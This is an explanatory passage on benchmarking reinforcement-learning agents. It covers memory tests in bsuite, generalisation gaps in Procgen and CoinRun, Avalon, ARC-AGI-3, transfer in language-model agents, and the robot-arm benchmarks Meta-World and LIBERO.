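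Guessing gives an average return of 0 and therefore an average regret of 1. In the main version of the test, an agent passes at a given length if its average regret over 10,000 episodes is below 75% of the regret from guessing. This means it has to be right in more than 62.5% of the episodes, including the early ones when it is still learning.

DQN and Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing at lengths above 1, because neither can carry information from one step to the next. A2C did well at every tested length up to 30 but no better than chance beyond that.

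The sharp cutoff comes from how Osband and colleagues trained A2C's recurrent network. They used backpropagation through time, which works backwards from the rewards in a sequence of recorded steps to determine which of the network's weights to change. Each sequence was 30 steps long. In an episode of up to 30 steps, the cue and the reward can fall within the same sequence, so training can strengthen whatever preserved the cue. In a longer episode they never do, so the network gets no training signal to preserve the cue.

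The result therefore shows a limit of the training, but not necessarily of the network. An evaluator could check this by training the network on sequences of 60 steps. If the cutoff moved to about 60, that would show the network could hold the cue for longer but had not learned to do so.

Memory is easy to confuse with credit assignment. In Memory Length, the decisive action comes immediately before the reward, so the agent does not have to work out which earlier action led to it. But to learn what to remember, the agent must still link the reward to an observation many steps earlier. A related experiment, Memory Bits, keeps the delay at two steps and varies the number of bits from 1 to 100, which tests how much an agent can remember rather than for how long.

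Memory Length is still useful for comparing network designs. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested S5, a network designed for long sequences, on this task. S5 did better than an LSTM, a common recurrent network. Its computing time also grew more slowly with sequence length than that of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

A language model could look up the cue if its harness kept the whole episode in the model's input, so the result would mostly reflect the harness.

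### Which settings to use

The bsuite paper describes some experiments in two ways. The main text has Deep Sea grids starting at N = 10, while the appendix starts at N = 5. The differences for Memory Length are larger:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Score | Share of runs with regret below 75% of random | Regret rescaled so that random play scores 0 and the optimum 1 |
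| Capability | Memory | Credit assignment |

An agent that guesses for 5,000 episodes and then answers perfectly would pass under the main text's rules, because its average regret is half that of guessing throughout. It would score 0 under the appendix's rules, which end the test after 1,000 episodes.

The memory label must be correct for both memory experiments. The appendix assigns them to credit assignment, but that would leave the memory category empty, and the published results include a memory score. The main text's other settings are the natural choice for comparisons with the detailed Deep Sea and Memory Length results because they accompany those results.

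The installed code determines the settings for a new run. Osband and colleagues explain in its documentation that each experiment's `sweep.py` file lists the sizes, `bsuite_num_episodes` gives the number of episodes, and `sweep.TAGS` groups experiments by capability. The inputs can also differ between the code and the paper. The paper describes two for Memory Length, but DI-engine's *Bsuite*, a guide to using the suite with another software library, lists three. The third input is always 0 in Memory Length and matters only in Memory Bits.

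Evaluators should also report the version of the code, because scores from different versions may not be comparable. Google DeepMind's *Releases* records that version 0.3.0 corrected the scoring of Cartpole Swingup and that version 0.3.1 fixed a bug that had put some experiments in the wrong category. Google DeepMind last updated the code in April 2024 and has since archived it, so users will have to make any further corrections themselves.

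### Exploration in richer environments

Deep Sea omits much of what makes exploration hard elsewhere. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders, catch a rope and jump over a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. As in Deep Sea, random play almost never reaches the reward. But the agent also has to recognise objects on the screen and time its jumps, so DQN's score of zero in 2015 does not prove that exploration was the problem.

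By 2021 an agent called Go-Explore was averaging more than 40,000 points, compared with a human reference score of about 4,750. Go-Explore keeps a record of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. One version returned by loading a saved state of the game, which a robot in the physical world could not do. An evaluator has to decide whether to allow this, because it removes much of the difficulty of getting back to a distant place.

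The Atari console is deterministic, so an agent can in principle succeed by replaying a fixed series of actions. Castro describes a common remedy called sticky actions, in which the game repeats the agent's previous action at random times instead of carrying out the new one.

MiniHack, released in 2021, offers more control than Atari and more variety than Deep Sea. It lets researchers build their own levels with the objects, monsters and rules of the dungeon game NetHack. In the simplest tasks, the agent has to reach a staircase in a lit room. Variants make the room larger or darker, or add monsters or traps. In the key-room tasks, the agent has to find a key, pick it up and unlock a door before it can reach the staircase.

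This lets the evaluator add one difficulty at a time. If an agent reaches the staircase in a small lit room but not in a large dark one, the evaluator can test a large lit room and a small dark one to find out whether size or darkness is responsible. If the agent fails in the key room, the evaluator can start it with the key. Success would then show that the agent can use the key but has trouble finding it or picking it up.

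### Checking that a memory test measures memory

Richer memory tests have the same problem with confounds. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) proposes a check for almost any environment. Evaluators compare an agent that sees only the current observation with a similar agent that receives more information about the state. If the extra information improves performance, the environment is "memory-improvable", and an agent with memory should be able to close at least part of the gap.

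The game Battleship illustrates which information to add to an agent's observations when testing memory. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In a second version, it sees a grid of all its previous shots and their results, which is what a perfect memory would provide. In a third, it also sees the ships. The third version is too high a standard for a memory test, because no memory could reveal ships that the agent has not yet found.

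Tao and colleagues found that some popular tests fail this check. In several simulated walking tasks, researchers hide either the positions or the speeds of the joints, so the agent must infer them from past observations. A recurrent agent that saw only the positions often did better than an agent without memory that saw everything. Its advantage cannot have come from inferring the speeds, since the other agent could already see them. The number of simulations running in parallel and the width of the network also changed scores considerably, so Tao and colleagues fix such settings for each environment.

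The POBAX suite contains environments that passed the check, including Battleship, two mazes and a version of the survival game Crafter with the inventory hidden. It excludes a third maze because that maze was also a hard exploration problem. Across 30 training runs per environment, three agents with memory did better than the agent without memory but worse than the one with extra information. This is good evidence that memory helped and that there is still room for improvement.

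Observing people can provide a similar check. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, published in 2023, introduced Memory Maze, in which an agent must repeatedly find objects in a maze. A human player collected rewards faster as each episode went on, as one would expect if remembering the layout helps. Agents at the time succeeded in small mazes but did worse than the human in large ones.

### Replacing old memories

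Memory Length rewards an agent for keeping one piece of information, but many tasks also require it to discard outdated information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces two sets of environments to test this.

In Endless T-Maze, the agent walks through a series of corridors. At the start of each one, it sees a cue to turn left or right at the end, and each new cue replaces the last. In Color-Cubes, the agent has to reach a cube of a given colour on a grid. It sees the colours only at certain moments, and cubes other than the target can jump to new positions while the agent moves.

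The team compared five agents: PPO-LSTM, which uses a recurrent network; GTrXL, which uses a transformer; FFM and SHM, which have specially structured memories; and one without memory. The table gives the share of episodes completed, averaged over ten training runs. "Random length" means that each corridor has between 1 and 10 steps.

| Task | PPO-LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
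| 1 corridor of 10 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 corridors of 10 steps | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 corridor of random length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3 corridors of random length | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10 corridors of random length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Color-Cubes, Trivial | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Color-Cubes, Medium and Extreme | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

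PPO-LSTM was clearly the best at replacing old cues. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to its forget gate, which learns when to discard information. Further tests, which varied the length and number of corridors, support this explanation. A recurrent network without gates succeeded on only some of the variations, one with simpler gates succeeded on more, and the LSTM succeeded on the most. In *Memory Gym*, Pleines also found that a gated recurrent network beat a transformer on memory tasks that continue indefinitely.

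The failures are harder to interpret. With three corridors, an agent that guesses every turn should succeed in one episode out of eight, and one that keeps following the first cue should succeed in one out of four if the cues are independent. FFM scored 0 when the corridors varied in length, so poor memory alone cannot explain its result. It may, for instance, have failed to turn at the right moment. Even with one corridor of random length, the agent without memory scored 0.24, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

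GTrXL did about as well as guessing in a single corridor but solved the easiest version of Color-Cubes every time. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that GTrXL trains poorly when rewards are rare, as they are in the corridors. If so, its low score in a single corridor reflects poor training rather than poor memory.

The harder versions of Color-Cubes do not distinguish between the agents. The Trivial version has one cube and one target, while the Medium version has three cubes, three successive targets and cubes that move. Because these changes come together, nobody can tell which one made the agents fail. Intermediate versions, such as one with three cubes that stay still, would help. The check by Tao and colleagues, which keeps all the colours constantly in view, would also help. If agents still failed, memory would not be their main difficulty.

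### Do small tests predict results in large environments?

Castro warns that a new benchmark for a specific capability can introduce experimenter bias, because its designers may build their own ideas about how agents should solve the task into the environment or its rewards. Castro therefore prefers environments that others designed for their own purposes, such as Atari games.

Deep Sea illustrates the concern. Bootstrapped DQN was the only one of the three agents to do well in it, and Ian Osband, the lead author of the bsuite paper, had earlier led that agent's development. Deep Sea has a single reward, the agent can't recover from a wrong move, and small penalties steer it away from the reward. These features favour an agent that commits to one direction for a whole episode. Other exploration problems, such as finding out what an unfamiliar object does, may favour different behaviour.

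Osband and colleagues reasonably reply, however, that a small environment removes most other possible causes of failure. Deep Sea also rests on a mathematical argument, which anyone can check, that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with N for random exploration but not for systematic exploration. Bootstrapped DQN could have done badly on the test, and it did when it used only one or three networks.

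Atari results also depend on researchers' choices. Castro notes that standard practice clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, so an agent receives the same reward whether the game awards 1 point or 1,000. Software libraries also differ on whether losing a life ends an episode, which can change scores substantially. Independent design did not prevent odd incentives, since doing nothing beat other simple policies in some games.

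One compromise is to modify a familiar environment. Castro mentions a version of Atari that hides part of the screen, which lets researchers study partial observability in games they did not design. They can then compare results with those from the original game, much as Tao and colleagues compare agents with more and less information. This reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it, because the researchers still choose what to hide.

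A central premise of bsuite is that an agent with high scores on its small tests is more likely to do well in a complex environment that requires the same capabilities, according to *bsuite applications*, a 2023 ICLR Blogposts guide to using the suite. The guide cites research in which insights from simple environments also held in more complex ones.

Castro's own earlier work supports a version of this idea. In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2021), Obando-Ceron and Castro studied Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, in small environments. They argued that carefully designed experiments in classic control tasks, such as Cart-Pole, and in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, can yield insights that transfer to the full Atari suite. They also improved DQN significantly by replacing its optimiser, RMSProp, with Adam. Adam also did better than RMSProp in most bsuite categories,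 but only slightly.

This evidence concerns changes to an algorithm, so it does not establish that an agent's exploration score in Deep Sea predicts its score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A direct test would rank about a dozen agents with different exploration methods separately in Deep Sea, MiniHack and Atari games with rare rewards. If these rankings agreed with one another, and did so more closely than with rankings from a memory test, that would be some evidence that Deep Sea measures a general ability to explore.

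Small tests are useful even without such evidence, because they can expose faults with little computation. In one example from an ICLR Blogposts guide, a missing minus sign had turned a learning rate of 0.001 into 1,000, and a reduced version of bsuite showed that something was wrong. One of the guide's authors had once lost about a day of training to the same mistake.

Failure in a small test is often more informative than success. An agent that cannot remember one bit for 40 steps is unlikely, under the same training conditions, to remember a door code for that long. An agent that passes may still fail a task that uses the door code, because it also has to notice the code, recognise that it will matter later and avoid confusing it with other things it sees.

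## Testing generalisation

Held-out levels help to show whether an agent has learned something general or has only memorised its training levels.

### The generalisation gap

The standard measure is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = mean return on training levels − mean return on held-out levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward, so if it is worth 1, the mean return equals the share of levels completed. One agent, trained on 500 levels, completed 97.9% of them but only 70.5% of new levels, a generalisation gap of about 0.27 in mean return.

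A small gap between the training and held-out scores doesn't indicate success if both scores are low. For example, an agent that acts at random has a gap of about 0. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends using the held-out score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows how misleading the gap can be without a comparison with random play. One of the games tested, Heist from the Procgen suite, gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. The agents trained on 200 levels with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. The evaluator can draw actions according to the policy's probabilities ("sampled") or always take the most probable action ("greedy").

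| Agent in Heist | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 8 million training steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 8 million training steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 25 million training steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The trained agent with the smallest gap between known and new levels did worse than random play on both. The agents trained for 25 million steps, which also trained on more copies of the game in parallel, did far better than random play on the levels they knew, but still no better than random play on new levels.

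The choice between sampled and greedy actions can determine whether an agent beats random play. In another Procgen game, Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with greedy ones. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari examined the code of 11 earlier projects that tested agents on held-out Procgen levels and found that nine did not explicitly set which to use in their evaluation code. A report should state which was used and give the random agent's score on both the training and held-out levels.

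Suppose method A scores 0.9 on training levels and 0.7 on held-out levels, while method B scores 0.65 and 0.6. A is the better choice for levels like the held-out ones, even though the gap between its two scores is larger. Some researchers still prefer methods with a small gap, because their training scores better predict their later performance. But B is worth considering only if the agent will face conditions that the held-out levels do not represent, and even then its small gap is weak evidence that it will perform well.

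### Procedural generation and CoinRun

Testing on new levels requires a large supply of them. In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can reserve some seeds for training and others for testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a Procgen experiment in which the agent trained on seeds 0 to 199 and the test levels used seeds from 200 upwards.

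CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number and size of the sections and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which practically every episode used a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels. They compared a three-layer image network with a deeper one from the IMPALA agent, and repeated everything five times with fresh training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

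| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: held-out | Gap | IMPALA network: training | IMPALA network: held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
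| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, the two networks generalised equally badly, but the deeper one improved much faster as the number of levels grew. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the small network's gap between training scores and scores on new levels shrank by 31 points, although about 10 of those points came from a lower training score. For the deeper network, nearly all of the reduction came from better results on new levels.

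Using the IMPALA network and 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues also tried regularisation, changes to training that discourage a network from fitting incidental details. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, noticeably reduced the generalisation gap. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a smaller effect. Covering random rectangles of the image with random colours helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining these last two methods with L2 regularisation worked only slightly better than using any one of the three alone, perhaps because they address similar causes.

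Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped most. The researchers either replaced some of its actions with random ones or gave it a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. This possibly helped because an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence of actions if random moves keep interrupting it. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as many as those with L2 regularisation, so the comparison is not entirely even.

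### Procgen

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. All the games use the same 15 actions and 64-by-64-pixel images, and recognising objects on the screen is a large part of the difficulty. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing this gap took up to 10,000 training levels.

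In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training score. The agent had less practice on each level, but Cobbe and colleagues suggest that it learned skills on the easier levels that it could use on the harder ones.

Another experiment imitated the way agents train on Atari games. Each episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next only after completing the current one. Agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game. They became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general, so an agent can score well on a fixed sequence with almost no ability to generalise.

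Training on 10,000 levels for every comparison would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually train on 200 levels on the easy setting or 500 on the hard one. Training on so few levels leaves a gap between training and test performance that better methods can reduce.

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most broadly supported recent result on unseen levels. The IMPALA network passes on a separate value for every position in its final image features. Trumpp and colleagues replaced these values with one average per feature, which makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. Their largest network had 35% fewer parameters than the IMPALA network and scored 17% higher on unseen levels, across all 16 games with five runs each. The improvement was greatest in games where the view does not follow the agent, which fits the idea that reduced sensitivity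 to position helps.

But the 17% figure is an interquartile mean, so it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores and is a poor measure of performance on the hardest games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) identifies these as Heist and Maze, where most earlier methods had barely beaten a random walk. In its approach, agents imitate demonstrators who are denied some information about the task and so have to explore. In Maze, an agent that imitated fully informed demonstrators did almost perfectly on the training levels, but its score on new levels fell slightly as training continued. An agent that imitated the "blindfolded" demonstrators did about as well on the training levels and kept improving on new ones. This is probably because blindfolded experts demonstrate how to look for the route through each maze, while fully informed experts demonstrate only the route itself.

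### Layouts, values, combinations and rules

Levels can be new in several ways, and good results on one kind of novelty do not guarantee good results on another.

| What is new | Example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A level from an unused seed of the same generator | Procgen |
| A value outside the training range | Stronger gravity than the agent has experienced | CARL |
| A combination of familiar parts | Climbing and jumping in one world after practising them separately | Avalon |
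| The rules | A game whose controls and goal the player has to discover | ARC-AGI-3 |

The survey of zero-shot generalisation uses friction and gravity to illustrate the difference between new values and new combinations of familiar values. During training, one of the two varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 stays within the training conditions. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values. In a test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5, both values are outside the training range.

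A new combination of familiar settings can be harder than it looks. On level ground, a wheel's grip is proportional to friction multiplied by gravity. In training, this product never fell below 0.5. Setting both values to 0.5 reduces it to 0.25, which gives the wheel half the lowest grip the agent has experienced. Evaluators should therefore check the quantities that affect the agent's behaviour as well as the settings they control.

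With a generator like Procgen's, the researcher chooses only the seeds and cannot easily ensure that a test level contains an unseen combination of features. CARL, a collection of environments used in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026), lets the researcher set features of the environment directly. The survey favours combining the two approaches, as in MiniHack, where a generator can fill in whatever the researcher leaves unspecified.

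The survey also warns that an agent that learns from scratch has no particular reason to respond correctly to values it has never encountered, unless its designers build in suitable prior knowledge or it can adapt during the episode. Failure under much stronger gravity is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty method than failure on new layouts.

New rules are the hardest kind of novelty to define, because almost any two games have something in common. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test that the ARC Prize Foundation uses. Its designers compare the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the single program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar. For example, if each separate solution takes 400 lines, a single program of 400 lines or fewer would suggest that the games overlap too much.

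One ARC-AGI-3 game can test more than one kind of novelty. *Schema* (2026) describes how later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. The first level therefore tests how a player handles new rules, and later levels also test how it handles new combinations of rules it has already seen.

### Avalon: one goal, twenty tasks

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a three-dimensional survival game for studying several of these kinds of novelty. The agent sees through the eyes of a character with a head, a body and two hands. Its reward is the change in its energy, which rises only when it eats and drops when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. The physics, actions and reward rule are the same in all 20 tasks, which differ only in the world where the agent starts.

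Each task has its own world generator, designed to require a particular skill. The generator for "climb" places food only where the agent must climb to reach it. Others put the food beyond a chasm that the agent has to bridge, or on a high ledge that it can reach by stacking objects. Sixteen basic tasks have one piece of food and at most one obstacle. Four compositional tasks, called "navigate", "find", "gather" and "survive", require several skills in sequence.

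For the human comparison, 32 volunteers played in virtual reality for about 215 hours in total. They played 1,000 test worlds, 50 for each task, and each world was played by at least five people. The scores in the table are normalised to the human average. The agents trained only on the basic tasks. PPO, DreamerV2 and IMPALA are learning algorithms, and DreamerV2 also learns a model that predicts what will happen next.

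| Task | PPO, 50 million steps | DreamerV2, 50 million | IMPALA, 50 million | IMPALA, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Climb | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Throw | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 16 basic tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Navigate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All 4 compositional tasks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

No training world appeared twice, so memorising particular layouts cannot explain the agents' low scores. Most had not mastered the skills. The agents also depended on a curriculum that made worlds harder after a success and easier after a failure. Without it, IMPALA did no better than random play.

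The agents may have scored low on the compositional tasks because they had not mastered the individual skills, rather than because they could not combine them. If an agent gets past a single obstacle 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will get past three in a row less than 3% of the time. A fair test of combining skills needs an agent that already performs each one reliably. Albrecht and colleagues found that agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on the compositional tasks as agents trained on all 20 tasks, but the scores were so close to zero that this is weak evidence of transfer. Their evidence of transfer between basic tasks is better, because agents failed to learn "climb", "descend" and "avoid" when trained on each task separately but partly learned them when trained on many tasks together.

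The generators do not guarantee that an agent uses the intended skill. At low difficulty, many worlds have more than one solution. Some agents opened doors by jumping while holding the latch instead of lifting it. The human players had spent their lives reaching, climbing and throwing, so the comparison shows how well the agents performed relative to people, but not how quickly they learned.

### Language models and unknown training data

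Researchers can list every training level for an agent trained from scratch, but not for a pretrained language model, so they cannot calculate an ordinary generalisation gap for the language model.

One way to test generalisation is to create new games and keep most of them secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that secrecy alone may not be enough, because a developer could have a model generate millions of puzzles similar to the public ones and train on the solutions. If the secret puzzles follow the same pattern, this training will help the model solve them too. The paper concludes that designers need to make private tasks differ from anything publicly available. The games are also made not to resemble existing video games, and their public names are four-character codes that reveal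 nothing about their content.

Results on the public games need particular caution. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on all 25 games. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' real codes from the models, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance or behaviour. They therefore concluded only that the public set was saturated.

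Evaluators can also compare scores on public and secret tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that one system solved 76.11% of the public tasks and 72.9% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles without interaction. Its developers had adjusted the system on the public tasks, so the small difference suggests that the adjustments also worked on the semi-private ones. The comparison cannot rule out that the underlying language models had trained on similar puzzles, which could have raised both scores.

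Another approach is to test a model before and after known extra training. The original training data may be unknown, but it is the same in both tests, so any change in the score comes from the extra training. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in one of five text-based environments and then tested it in all five, with scores out of 100.

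| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

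Training raised scores by an average of about 41 points in the training environment but only 3.4 points in other environments. Skills transferred well within an environment. For example, training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. An evaluator who tested only new tasks in the same environment would therefore greatly overestimate how widely the training had helped.

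Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to depend on this list. Training the model on BabyAI without the list could confirm this explanation.

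Surface similarity between two environments does not reliably predict how well training in one transfers to the other. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that language-model agents improved more in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, after training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban than after training on the more realistic ALFWorld. Training tended to transfer better from environments that required agents to process more information and plan more.

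### Faults to look for

An agent may score poorly on held-out levels because it trained on too few levels, not because the method is limited. In RandomMazes, another environment from the CoinRun study, agents completed 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, but 98% after training on 64,000. To check for this, the evaluator can train the same agent on progressively larger sets of levels. If the held-out score keeps rising, the method can generalise but needs more examples.

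Test levels that are easier than the training levels can hide a failure to generalise, and harder ones can create a gap that has nothing to do with memorisation. The random agent's gap between the two sets is a first check for a difference in difficulty. In Heist it was 0.39, which is within sampling error but still large enough to matter beside the trained agents' gap of 1.54. A stronger check is to train another agent on an unlimited supply of other levels. That agent should score about the same on both sets if they are equally difficult.

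Small test sets also make comparisons unstable. Keshari tested the same Heist agents on three random selections of levels. The difference between two types of network was statistically significant with one selection (p = 0.028) but not with another (p = 0.27). Evaluators should use several selections and choose them in advance.

An agent can sometimes do well on levels it did not train on by repeating behaviour that works on every level. To detect this, the evaluator can train an agent without letting it see the screen. If this agent does well on the held-out levels, they can be solved without responding to what is new in them. Procgen's designers used such agents to help set the zero point for their normalised scores. In the game Dodgeball, Keshari's agents scored 1.09 on held-out levels, more than twice the 0.47 of random play, but their normalised score was −0.02, so they did no better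 than an agent that could not see the screen.

CoinRun has a related weakness because the coin is always at the far right. Even a perfect score on thousands of unseen levels therefore cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that only heads right. When researchers moved the coin in a later experiment, agents ignored it.

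## Testing manipulation and physical reasoning

Many robot-arm tests have the same weakness as CoinRun's fixed coin. If a bowl always starts in nearly the same place, an agent can pick it up by repeating a practised movement, without locating the bowl or using the instruction.

### What a robot-arm task requires

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up the ketchup next to the plate and put it in a basket. The robot has to recognise the ketchup and locate the plate and the basket, control contact so that the gripper does not knock the bottle over, and reach, grasp, lift, carry and release in that order. As in any manipulation task, failure alone does not show which of these went wrong.

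Success can be just as ambiguous, because the task may not have required all three abilities. An agent that receives the bottle's coordinates does not need to recognise it in an image. If the bottle never moves, the agent can follow a memorised path, and if the scene allows only one task, it can ignore the instruction.

### Meta-World and its two sets of rewards

Meta-World, introduced in 2019, has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or putting an object in a given place. At each step the agent chooses four numbers, three to move the hand and one to set the gripper. It observes 39 numbers, including the coordinates of the hand and of up to two objects. Meta-World therefore tests control with almost no demand on perception. Its rewards also guide the agent through the steps in order, first to the object, then to a grasp and then to the goal.

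The benchmark divides its tasks in two ways. In MT10 and MT50, an agent trains on 10 or 50 tasks and is scored on the same ones, with varying positions for objects and goals. This measures whether one agent can learn many skills at once. In ML10 and ML45, the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has a few episodes to adapt to each of five others. These splits also hide the goal's coordinates, so the agent has to infer the goal from its rewards. A low score may therefore reflect poor exploration as well as poor transfer of skills. The five test tasks are new to the agent but public, so researchers can still tune their methods on them.

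*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's reward functions had been replaced without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the old rewards reached about 1,200 per step, while the new ones stay between 0 and 10. Researchers had kept comparing results across the two versions. The table gives the MT10 success rates (%) of three methods for sharing a neural network among tasks.

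| Method | Published comparison | Rerun with old rewards | Rerun with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, MOORE led Soft Modularization by 17 points. When both used the new rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead, and on MT50 the two were nearly equal. MOORE's apparent advantage came from the rewards, although the arm, the objects and the definition of success were the same. Meta-World+ offers both versions of the rewards, and evaluators should state which one they used.

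### LIBERO and what its suites isolate

LIBERO contains 130 simulated tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people steering the arm. Agents usually learn by imitating the demonstrations, and a run counts as a success if the objects end up as the instruction requires. Most researchers now report results on four suites of ten tasks:

| Suite | What differs between tasks | What stays the same |
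|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the right bowl is, with an identical bowl elsewhere | The objects and the destination |
| Object | Which object to pick up | The pick-and-place action |
| Goal | What to do | The objects and their layout |
| Long | Objects, layouts and goals, in longer tasks | Nothing in particular |

Liu and colleagues built the suites to study robots that learn one task after another. If a robot has learned nine tasks in the Object suite, its progress on the tenth shows how well it carries over knowledge about objects.

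Researchers now mostly use LIBERO to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They train a model on demonstrations of all the tasks and then test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the objects' starting positions differ between training and testing, by amounts too small to notice. Used this way, the suites no longer isolate the transfer of knowledge, and a score of 97% on Spatial shows that a model can perform ten tasks it has practised.

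The suites also differ in how much they require language. In the Object suite, a model can usually tell from the scene which task to perform, but all ten Goal tasks share one scene. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports that one model succeeded about 98% of the time on both suites with English instructions. When the instructions were translated into nine other languages, its success rate was 73–98% on Object but only 6–15% on Goal. A high Object score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

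### LIBERO-Plus: changing one condition at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered seven conditions one at a time in *LIBERO-Plus*, without retraining the models. The table gives the percentage success rates of three of the ten models they tested.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
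| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
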